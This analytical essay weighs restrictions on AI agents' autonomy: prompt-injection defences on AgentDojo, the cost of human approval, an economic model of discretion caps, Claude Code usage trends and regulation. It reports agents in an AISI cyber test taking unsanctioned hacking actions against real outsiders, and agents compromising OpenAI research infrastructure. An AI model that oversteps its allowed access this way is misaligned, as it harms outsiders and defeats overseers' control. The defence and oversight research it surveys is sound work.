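Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) is a system that checks every tool call against a list of rules. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the request in Alice's latest email. At first the rules allow only a search for that email. Once the agent finds that the request is for a summary on Slack, a language model proposes wider rules. Ordinary software then checks whether each proposal widens or narrows what the agent can do. Narrower rules take effect at once, and wider ones need approval.

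With GPT-4o, Progent cut the share of successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. To imitate a careless user, the test automatically approved every change that loosened the agent's rules. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each of these changes, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of rule changes loosened the rules, so the reviewer had little to do.

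CaMeL, another design from 2025, is stricter. One model receives only the user's request and writes a complete program for the task. A second model reads the untrusted emails and files but cannot call tools, so hidden instructions can't add a step to the program. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the original drop in task completion on AgentDojo as comparatively modest, but later reruns found larger drops. In *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026), an adapted version stopped every attack but completed only 29.9% of ordinary tasks, against 70.1% for an unprotected agent. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) also reports that CaMeL blocked every attack with its security policies on, but task completion collapsed. With the policies off, 138 of 141 attacks of one kind succeeded on one model.

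The newer systems mostly fall between these two. Ma and Schmid's own system, SecureClaw, keeps private data away from the agent and gives it reference numbers and short summaries instead. A separate program carries out only the exact request the policy approved. With GPT-4o mini, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 31.5% to 0.6%, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 70.1% to 60.8%.

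*Bounded Agents* (2026) tests a system that forbids dangerous combinations of actions, such as reading private data and then sending something outside the company. Claude Sonnet 4.6's task completion rate was 13.9 percentage points lower under these rules, or 8.6 points lower when a simulated person could approve actions the system held for review. To test security, the researchers inserted the attacker's tool call directly, as if the model had already followed the attacker's instructions. Of 609 attacks of all kinds, 18 (3.0%) succeeded, none of them data theft.

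It may be possible to restrict an agent without lowering its task success, though the evidence here comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark where this is easy. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that its system, Randori, achieves near-perfect security with the same task success as the unprotected agent, and Progent came close to this.

### Tasks that change along the way

An agent told to pay a bill in a named file can plan to read the file and then send the money before it starts. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentDyn* that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need a change of plan. A defence can therefore score well on AgentDojo by holding the agent to its first plan. The researchers built 60 tasks that each require the agent to change its plan and follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a request to log in before checking out. The table gives their results for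 GPT-4o. DRIFT is a defence that starts from a plan but uses a second check to allow some departures from it.

| Protection | Attacks that succeed | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 53.3% |
| Progent | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| DRIFT | 0.8% | 30.0% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL's perfect security here has no value, because switching the agent off would be just as secure. With the larger number of tools, Progent often mispredicted which ones the agent would need, and these errors built up until it was blocking almost everything useful.

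Li and colleagues also told the agents to finish every task without asking the user to confirm anything, because agents that stopped to ask scored much worse. This makes the comparison between defences fair, but in a real deployment a restricted agent could ask the user for approval, and the results show how restricted agents perform without that option.

Ordinary work probably lies between the two benchmarks. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) tested permissions based on a plan drawn up from the user's request alone. These permissions reduced attack success by about 93%, but at least 15% of harmless tasks needed a tool that the plan had left out. If the refund agent hit such a gap in 15 of its 100 cases and the clerk settled those cases by hand, the work would take 90 minutes, which is more than the hour the strict shop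 has.

An agent that follows a fixed plan can produce wrong results as well as incomplete ones. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, where one agent delegates professional tasks to four specialists. Sometimes a specialist couldn't find data for the right machine or dates and returned data for a close match instead. The delegating agent had written its program before seeing the reply, so it continued with the wrong data. CaMeL lowered task success by an average of 21.6 points across five models. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, so better planning seems to reduce the loss.

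### How bad would an attack have to be?

Whether such losses are worth accepting depends on how often attacks occur and how much harm they do. SecureClaw lowered completion by 9.3 percentage points on tasks with no attack. On tasks under attack, it raised completion by 9.4 points, from 47.2% to 56.6%, since a hijacked agent often fails to do its real job. By these figures, the gain in completed tasks would offset the loss only if about half of all tasks contained an attack.

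Nobody's inbox is that bad, and the case for the restriction has to rest on the harm it prevents. Let *a* be the share of tasks that contain an attack, *L* the loss from a successful one, and *v* the value of a completed task. SecureClaw prevents about 31 successes for every 100 attacks, so when attacks are rare it is worthwhile if

*a* × 0.31 × *L* > 0.093 × *v*

or roughly *L* > 0.3*v*/*a*. In the refund shop, an unfinished case costs the clerk six minutes. If one message in 1,000 contains an attack, a successful attack would have to cost the shop more than 30 hours of the clerk's time. An agent that can bulk-edit every customer's account could easily do that much damage. An agent that can only save notes probably couldn't, unless the notes mislead somebody.

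The gain looks smaller with newer models, at least against the benchmark's attacks. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' multi-agent version of AgentDojo, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against an unprotected GPT-4.1, but 1.5% against Fable 5 and none of 949 against GPT-5.5. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tried the banking tasks on two current models and found no successful attacks even without protection. Its strict list of allowed actions reduced task success from 100% to 80% because it blocked one legitimate first payment to a new payee, though the sample was 20 pairs of tasks and attacks, so the size of the drop means little. If an attack succeeds 1.5% of the time instead of 31.5%, and the restriction prevents just as much legitimate work, a successful attack would have to do about 20 times as much damage to justify the restriction.

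I would not conclude that restrictions have become unnecessary, though, and neither do these papers.

The attacks in AgentDojo are old and public, and developers may well have trained newer models to resist them. *Bounded Agents* cites a competition with 272,000 attacks, which succeeded against all 13 leading models at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. These benchmarks also don't cover the agent's own mistakes, and limiting its reach contains those just as well.

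### The price in time

Restrictions take time even when the agent finishes the job. Anthropic reports that among its business customers, people who use auto mode, in which a model reviews the agent's actions, submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). This correlation may arise because people with more work to hand over are keener to switch the mode on, and the number of pull requests doesn't measure the quality of the extra code. Still, waiting for approvals plausibly slows people down, since the agent does nothing until somebody answers.

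Some designs also need more computation. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts two defences for agents that operate a computer through its screen, and measures how much extra text the models process. The overhead was 1.88 times for the CaMeL-style defence and 29.6 times for the other, which replans at every step.

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model the human side of the cost. Several agents share one person, and each lacks some piece of information. An agent can search for it, ask the person, or get on with other parts of its task. The total cost adds up delay, searching, interruptions and the time spent answering. If the records contain the answer with probability *p*, and a search finds an answer that is there with probability *α*, then after *k* failed searches the next one succeeds with probability

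*q*(*k*) = *pα*(1 − *α*)^*k* / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *α*)^*k*)

Suppose the refund agent can't tell whether a parcel arrived. If *p* is 0.5 and *α* is 0.8, its first search has a 40% chance of success. If that search fails, a second has a 13% chance, and asking the clerk starts to look better.

An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask earlier, because the clerk can answer while the agent carries on. Which question the clerk should take first depends on all the others waiting, so ranking each agent's question separately can't give the best order. In 864 simulated cases, a method that accounted for how pairs of tasks delay each other had an average cost 18% to 31% lower than three common rules for when to ask. A company can therefore reduce part of the cost of human involvement through better scheduling, without giving its agents more freedom. However, the model assumes that the clerk's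 answers are always right.

### When people improve the result

Human involvement can also improve the work. *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) compared agents that could message a person with agents that worked alone. In the trial with real users, 99 people worked with a GPT-4o agent. They preferred the joint result to the lone agent's in 86% of comparisons for travel plans, 74% for data analysis and 66% for summaries of related research.

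This comparison is less decisive than it sounds, because the agent working alone received only the original request, while the other could learn what the user wanted along the way. People may also favour a plan they helped to write. And the comparison doesn't count the user's time, which is the main thing an agent is supposed to save.

With a limit of 30 steps, agents often finished fewer tasks when working with a simulated user than when working alone. On travel planning, GPT-4o delivered a plan 87.3% of the time alone and 73.5% with a simulated user, although the average quality of finished plans rose from 0.591 to 0.667. If unfinished plans count as zero, GPT-4o scores slightly higher alone (0.52 against 0.49), while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores higher with the user (0.64 against 0.57). Many of the failures came from agents ignoring or repeating messages, and these are 2024 models, so the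 drop in completion may be smaller for current ones.

Later studies mostly find that human involvement improves results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites three other systems in which people and agents together outperformed agents alone. In *ProSoftArena* (2026), a person could take over from an agent working in a code editor. On one level of task, this raised the success rate of Qwen2.5-VL, a weaker model, from 6.7% to 66.7% and cut the average number of steps from 44.6 to 12.5. Letting the agent decide when to ask for help improved results much less, because it rarely asked. *DeskCraft* (2026) found a similar problem with GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2.6, which did worst on tasks where they needed to ask the user something and tended to act on their first guess instead.

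People seem to contribute mainly information. *Atria Dawn* (2026) asked participants to recall the most serious difficulty in each of their tasks with agents. People got the work moving again in 76.0% of the 588 difficulties, and the agent recovered alone in 23.0%. The help was usually extra context or clearer requirements (35.2%), or a diagnosis or change of method (34.7%). People took over the work in only 0.7%. Participants are probably more likely to remember difficulties where somebody had to step in, but this bias is less likely to explain such a large difference between the kinds of help.

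These findings fit with the losses on AgentDyn, because the two sets of studies restrict different things. The agents in *Collaborative Gym* kept all their tools and gained a way to talk to someone. They had less autonomy but no less reach. The agents in AgentDyn lost access to tools and could not ask for it back. *Bounded Agents* tested both conditions, and simulated approval recovered 5.3 of the 13.9 points that its restrictions had cost. A company that narrows an agent's permissions should therefore give it a quick way to request more, and someone competent to answer. (If the person approves everything, as many do, the extra completed work comes back along with the risk.)

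### A test with the internet switched on

A July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, shows what can happen when an agent has more access than its task needs. AISI tests models' cybersecurity skills under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off (*Incident Report*, 2026). In 122 attempts at two challenges, models took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, according to AISI's technical report, quoted by Willison. The actions targeted real people and organisations, but they failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm. They came from ten of the 122 runs, according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*.

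The challenges could be solved as intended without acting against outsiders. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* reports that some agents had instructions for the intended solution and took the harmful route anyway. The agents could therefore affect far more than their task required, and they used that ability in about one run in 12.

AISI gave the models wide access because it wanted to find out the most they could do. The evaluator's task may need more access than the agent's, but it probably didn't need this much. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI is adding real-time monitoring and finer-grained network controls to future tests. The controls would let an agent reach only part of the internet.

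The incident included no comparison with narrower access, so it is unclear how many harmful actions a limit would have prevented or how much the test would have lost. It also doesn't show how often the models would behave this way in ordinary use, where the filters are on. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) notes that the agents had no instruction to avoid the internet. In August, AISI was also not yet sure when the agents understood that their actions were real, so it is hard to say how much a clearer instruction would have helped.

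An agent can also accidentally be given more access than it needs. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three earlier incidents in which Anthropic's models got into real computer systems during tests. The models had internet access only because someone had misconfigured an outside supplier's test environment.

### Is the smallest workable autonomy the best amount?

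Removing access that a task never uses has almost no downside. It is harder to decide whether to restrict freedom that is useful but risky. Bengt Holmström introduced an economic model of this choice, which Ricardo Alonso and Niko Matouschek later generalised. In the model, a principal, such as an employer, decides how much freedom to give an agent who knows more about the situation but wants something slightly different.

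Suppose the correct refund is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £100, represented by a state *θ* between 0 and 1. Only the agent can see *θ*. The shop's loss is the square of the error, (*x* − *θ*)², where *x* is the payment. The agent always wants to pay *θ* + 0.1, which is £10 too much. The shop can't check individual payments, but it can limit which amounts the agent may choose.

| Rule | What happens | Expected loss |
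|---|---|---|
| No discretion | Every customer gets £50 | 1/12 ≈ 0.0833 |
| Full discretion | Every customer gets £10 too much | 0.1² = 0.0100 |
| Free choice up to £90 | £10 too much, but never more than £90 | ≈ 0.0087 |

The last rule is the best one possible. With a cap of *c*, the expected loss is

0.1² × (*c* − 0.1) + [0.1³ + (1 − *c*)³] / 3

The first part covers customers who get £10 too much, and the second covers customers whose refunds hit the cap. The total is smallest at *c* = 0.9, where it is 0.0080 + 0.0007. The agent hits this cap whenever the correct refund is above £80. Those correct refunds average £90, so £90 is the best single amount to pay all of these customers.

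Most of the benefit comes from giving the agent discretion. Full discretion removes 88% of the loss that occurs with none, and the cap then removes 13% of what is left. If the bias were larger and the agent overpaid by £30, full discretion would be worse than none (a loss of 0.0900 against 0.0833), but a cap of £70 would beat both, with a loss of 0.0540. The shop should give the agent no choice only when the bias reaches £50.

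The least autonomy that works can be far from the best amount. Suppose the shop would accept an average loss of 0.05. The lowest cap that meets this standard is a little over £48. Raising the cap to £90 would cut the loss by more than 80%, but a shop that followed the rule "no more autonomy than the task needs" would stop at £48. If the shop set the standard at 0.0087 instead, the minimum would also be the best cap. But it would have to compare all the caps to find that standard, so it would already know which cap was best.

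Several of the model's assumptions fail for AI agents, and not all in the same direction. The most serious failure is in the assumption that the agent's bias is small, steady and known. An agent that follows a hidden instruction may do whatever the attacker wants. If there is a 1% chance that an attacker controls the agent and makes it pay the most it can, the best cap falls from £90 to about £87, and at 5% it falls to about £80. Squared loss may also understate irreversible harm, such as a leak of every customer's address, and a harsher penalty for large losses would favour tighter limits.

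The model also assumes that the agent knows the right answer. The studies of human help suggest that the agent often lacks information that the user could give it, and more discretion then only gives it more room to guess. The model leaves out the shop's options to answer a question, inspect a payment or cancel one. These make it safer to let the agent prepare more of the work, but they take up time in the clerk's hour.

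A single cap is also much simpler than a real set of permissions, where one grant may allow more reading and another more writing. In the model, the agent can't pay more than the cap, but a real agent with a £90 limit on each payment might send the same customer two refunds of £60. The shop would have to limit the total for each order as well as the size of each payment.

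## Why are agents given more autonomy over time?

Even if the refund shop found the best cap for its agent, it might not keep that cap for long. People let agents do more as they get used to them, vendors change the default settings, and companies that hand over more work may get ahead of those that don't. Writers on AI were arguing about this pressure to give agents more autonomy well before AI agents were on sale.

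### Tools that advise and agents that act

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed building advanced AI as a tool. His example was Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it but doesn't drive the car. A tool and an agent would both calculate which action best serves some goal, but the tool would explain that action and its likely consequences to a person, while the agent would carry it out. Karnofsky thought the Singularity Institute, a research group worried about dangerous AI, had overlooked this safer design.

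The independent writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that businesses that let AI systems act will beat those that rely on a person to read a tool's advice and act on it, because using a person is slow and expensive. He also argued that a system that can act should learn more than one that can only answer, because it can choose what to look up, which experiments to run and how to use its computing time. Even a customer who wants only advice might therefore get better advice from an agent.

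The economic argument has held up well in software. The chatbots of 2022 were close to Karnofsky's tools, since they wrote text for a person to use. Coding agents now run commands themselves, and many users have turned off the prompts that let them reject a command. Evidence for the technical argument is weaker. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI researchers said that the company's coding agent, Codex, helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. But they credited people with the sampled ideas behind the earlier GPT-6 Astra, and complained about the agents' research judgement.

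The way people use agents still matches part of Karnofsky's proposal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an account of the company's own research, reports that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what its coding agents produced. Claude Code users also make most of the planning decisions and reject far more plans than individual commands. They treat the agent as an adviser when deciding what to do, then let it do the work. But Karnofsky wanted a person to decide on every action, and that protects people only if the person is willing to reject the tool's advice. If the person follows all of it, the tool is in effect an agent that works more slowly.

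### What experienced users do

The best record of how people's supervision changes with experience is Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

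Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the interruption rate is weak evidence of careful monitoring. Anthropic points out that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. If their turns also last longer, they have more time to interrupt each one, so the rate per turn could rise even if they don't watch more closely.

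People also interrupt agents for different reasons, and only sometimes because they have caught a mistake. Of 500,000 interruptions that Claude classified, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% happened because the user already had enough help to continue alone.

Another weakness of the comparison by experience is that heavy users may have been readier to trust an agent from the start. In that case, some of the rise from 20% to 40% reflects who stayed rather than changes in individual users. The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. Claude Code also required manual approval by default at the time, and new users may not have found the setting that turns this off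 yet.

Agents also limit their own autonomy by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of the stops that Anthropic sampled, it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation. Anthropic warns that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments. Still, an agent may act less autonomously than its settings allow, even when its user has turned off every approval prompt.

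### Is there unused autonomy?

Anthropic describes its findings as a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. Its evidence is that the longest turns have become longer, along with data from its own staff's use of Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

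The staff figures show that people stepped in less and got better results, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to delegate more, but they don't show that the models had more autonomy than they needed. If the models improved over those months, people may have stepped in less because less went wrong, and the gap between what the agents could do and what they were allowed to do may not have changed.

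Abilities have grown since. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives METR's time horizon for Claude Mythos Preview as at least 16 hours, up from nearly five hours for the model in the February comparison. By Anthropic's reasoning, the overhang may now be larger.

"Overhang" also suggests a gap that should be closed, without accounting for how much autonomy the task needs. Under least agency, it is normal for an agent to have unused ability. This becomes a problem when supervising the agent takes time that people need for something else.

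### Trust, habit and deadlines

Why people give an agent more autonomy matters as much as how much they give it. More autonomy may be justified if the agent has earned trust by doing good work, but people who are just tired of approving its actions may give it more than they would choose on reflection. Usage records can't distinguish between these reasons because both show up as approvals.

Practitioners may give agents more autonomy because they come to trust them or because they get used to permission requests. In an October 2026 study by Salerno and colleagues, 31.8% of survey respondents said they watch an agent less closely after it has performed reliably several times, and 57.0% of those asked about permissions were more willing to grant one if they trusted the tool or its vendor. One interviewee came to trust the tools more as they matured. Another worried about permissions at first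 but kept seeing similar requests, and "after that, I stopped caring".

Deadlines had a similar effect. An interviewee with three hours to deliver something described generating the code, testing it and shipping it without reading it. In the survey, 42.1% said they sometimes reduce or skip their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. These are self-reports from volunteers, many recruited through professional contacts and online communities, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

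The same people were much stricter about some kinds of access than others. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only permissions, and 82.2% were more willing in a controlled or isolated environment. But 61.7% said they would never grant access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said they would never grant administrator access. People don't always refuse what they say they would when a permission prompt appears, but the answers suggest that many are more comfortable letting an agent work independently than giving it broad access.

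Salerno and colleagues conclude that software should not treat repeated approval as a stable preference. Some systems learn from users' past decisions when to stop asking for approval. Suppose the refund shop's software drops the approval step once the clerk has approved 50 payments in a row, and the agent gets 4% of cases wrong. A clerk who catches every mistake has a 13% chance (0.96^50) of approving all of any given 50 payments. A clerk who catches 13.6% of mistakes, the rate among the testers in Anthropic's study, rejects about 0.5% of payments and has a 76% chance of approving all 50. The rule is therefore more likely to remove the approval step where the clerk misses most mistakes, even though the agent is no more accurate there.

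A better rule would base the agent's autonomy on its error rate in a carefully checked sample of its work. If the rate stayed low, the shop could reasonably give the agent more freedom, and it could take that freedom back if the rate rose.

### A change of default

Anthropic announced that from 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode, in which a model, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. Users had previously had to choose this mode. Anthropic's evidence included the study in which that reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than people did. In August, auto mode remained optional for Enterprise customers and for those using Claude through the API or other companies' cloud services, though Anthropic planned to make it the default there too. On 22 October, it said auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps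 on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week.

Many users had removed the approval prompts long before this. A quarter of interactive sessions already started with permission checks off. As of June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without approval. For 5%, the rule allowed any command, and another 43% had rules nearly as broad, such as allowing anything written in Python. The share with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

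The new default therefore gives an agent more autonomy if its user used to approve each action. If the user used to run it with no checks and accepts auto mode, the agent is under more control, because the reviewer can block actions that previously went straight through. Auto mode also suspends the broadest of the users' own rules while it is on. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode partly to stop engineers from bypassing checks, and about 10% of its sessions since mid-May had included at least one blocked action.

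Defaults matter because most people don't change them, as Cihon and colleagues found with developers who used AutoGen. Anthropic does not override a default that a user has pinned, but it may ask other users once whether they want to switch. A user who has never opened the settings has not judged how much autonomy their tasks need, and the vendor can't judge it either because it doesn't know what the tasks will be. Auto mode is the same setting whether the agent is correcting a spelling mistake or changing a live database, even though Anthropic advises people to review changes to live databases themselves.

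Vendors also have a commercial interest in agents that do more. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* notes that usage-based pricing lets customers spend more as they find more value, and an agent uses very little while it waits an hour for approval. Anthropic said in its announcement that auto mode makes its models more practical to leave running for hours. Vendors therefore have more reason to look for evidence that approvals are unnecessary than for evidence that they are worth the wait, though this doesn't mean the safety evidence is wrong.

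### How much work AI companies delegate

AI companies also face this pressure because agents may help them build the next model sooner. OpenAI reported in November that, in October, its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that the rise could come partly from researchers choosing better tasks to delegate.

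Researchers at OpenAI are evidently willing to hand over work that an agent will probably not finish alone. This makes sense when a failed attempt wastes little more than computing time, but it wouldn't for issuing refunds. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. A single level of autonomy for "research" would therefore be wrong for at least one of these two kinds of work.

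The amount of agent work has grown even faster. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. For October, The Rundown AI reports an average of 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, or nearly 46 hours. A researcher who spent the whole day supervising could give each hour of agent work about ten and a half minutes. At that volume, researchers can no longer approve every action. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, 62% more than in September, although some of the increase may reflect a move to more expensive models.

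Few researchers would want to go back to working without the best agents. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep access to these agents for three months.

Anthropic instead measures how much of its AI research and development Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The share was 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work and fully autonomous in none of it. Anthropic compiled its list of tasks from about 15,000 examples in internal records, and Claude rated its own part in them, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

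People at Anthropic mostly supervise the software that monitors agents. In August, the company's monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions. Each week, another system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts after the agents have acted, and about 50 of these reach a person. The low blocking rate alone can't show whether the agents rarely do anything dangerous or the monitor misses things.

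This delegation may already be speeding up development. According to The Rundown AI, METR found in a November assessment that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explains most of the acceleration. The assessment was not a controlled experiment, and the gain may not extend to research with vaguer goals. But a rival company that read it would have a reason to delegate more, so Gwern's economic argument also applies to the companies that build the agents.

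Companies sometimes impose restrictions. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August it restricted its Astra model further because of early signs that the model had dangerous hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but about 85% of what was freed went to other models, so the restriction mostly shifted training rather than reducing it.

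OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules at about the same time as the company published its September figures on faster research (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). If competition pushes companies to delegate work to agents, a company that holds back alone falls behind the others, and a rule that binds all of them would remove that disadvantage.

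### Limits on autonomy

Several proposals would limit agents' autonomy. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues want developers not to build fully autonomous agents, Yoshua Bengio wants AI that doesn't act at all, and Feng and colleagues want independent bodies to certify how autonomous an agent may be. The EU has passed a law on human oversight, and Singapore's government has published guidance on agents. Most of these cap autonomy or require oversight, and only Singapore's guidance recommends something like limiting agents to the minimum autonomy a task needs.

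| Proposal | What it limits or requires | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues | Ceiling: no fully autonomous agents | None |
| Bengio's Scientist AI | Ceiling: no independent action | None |
| Autonomy certificates | Ceiling: a maximum level for each agent | None |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Human oversight | Binding on high-risk systems once it applies |
| Singapore's framework | Minimum access, plus human checkpoints | Voluntary |

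In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues argue that the more control people give an agent, the greater the risks to people. Their highest level of autonomy is a system that can write and run its own code without human control. Feng and colleagues agree that the risks of fully autonomous agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but think careful development may be justified in a closed environment or where human intervention would make the result worse.

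A ban on full autonomy would also leave open most decisions about ordinary agents. It would allow Level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale both for the strict refund shop's seven-tool agent, which needs that level, and for a task that needs only Level 2.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a more radical limit on autonomy in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would form theories about the world and answer questions with honest estimates of its uncertainty, but would have no goals of its own and take no actions. This is close to Karnofsky's tool, and Gwern's objection applies to it. Customers may prefer a system that does the work, and a developer could build an agent by repeatedly asking the Scientist AI what to do next and doing it.

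Bengio and colleagues offer a partial answer: use the Scientist AI as a guardrail. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action causes harm, and the system would block the action if the estimate were too high. As an automated reviewer, it would have the same difficulty as auto mode when the harm depends on what the user wanted. Using it this way also means accepting that other people will go on building agents.

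To get one of Feng and colleagues' autonomy certificates, a developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level of autonomy and no higher. The outside body, which might be a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. If the agent later got a tool for editing a database, for example, the developer would have to renew the certificate.

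Certifying an agent's autonomy is difficult because developers don't control it alone. Anthropic concludes from its usage data that the model, the user and the product determine it together. A certifier could rate Claude Code at Level 4 because the agent stops for approval, but a user could then approve everything automatically. The certificate would have to cover the settings users can change, or the vendor would have to lock them. A vendor that changes its defaults twice in three months would also need frequent renewals, although Feng and colleagues expect minor updates to be recertified faster.

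Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid trusting it too much, override its output and stop it. The oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, context and level of autonomy, but the law doesn't require anyone to check whether the task needs that much autonomy. It would probably not cover the refund agent.

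The Act originally set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until no later than December 2027 for the uses the Act lists and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Whether Article 14 binds a company yet depends on the amended timetable for its kind of system.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) argues that people often cannot provide the oversight such policies require, and that the policies then lend legitimacy to systems that don't deserve it. This objection also applies to Article 14. Anthropic objects more narrowly that requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and says that rules should focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic would benefit commercially from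 such a rule, but Article 14 mostly takes this approach already. It prescribes a specific check in only one main case, where two people must normally confirm a match made by a remote biometric identification system.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) comes closest to least agency. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and data to what its task requires, and to decide when a person must approve its actions, such as before an irreversible one. It also warns that people may come to trust an agent too much, and recommends checking that their oversight still works. Its advice on access sets a minimum in the sense of least privilege, but it gives no way to work out the fewest or the most checkpoints a task needs, so it sets no such minimum for independence. The refund shop could follow the advice on access and still have to decide how often the clerk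 should check the agent's work.
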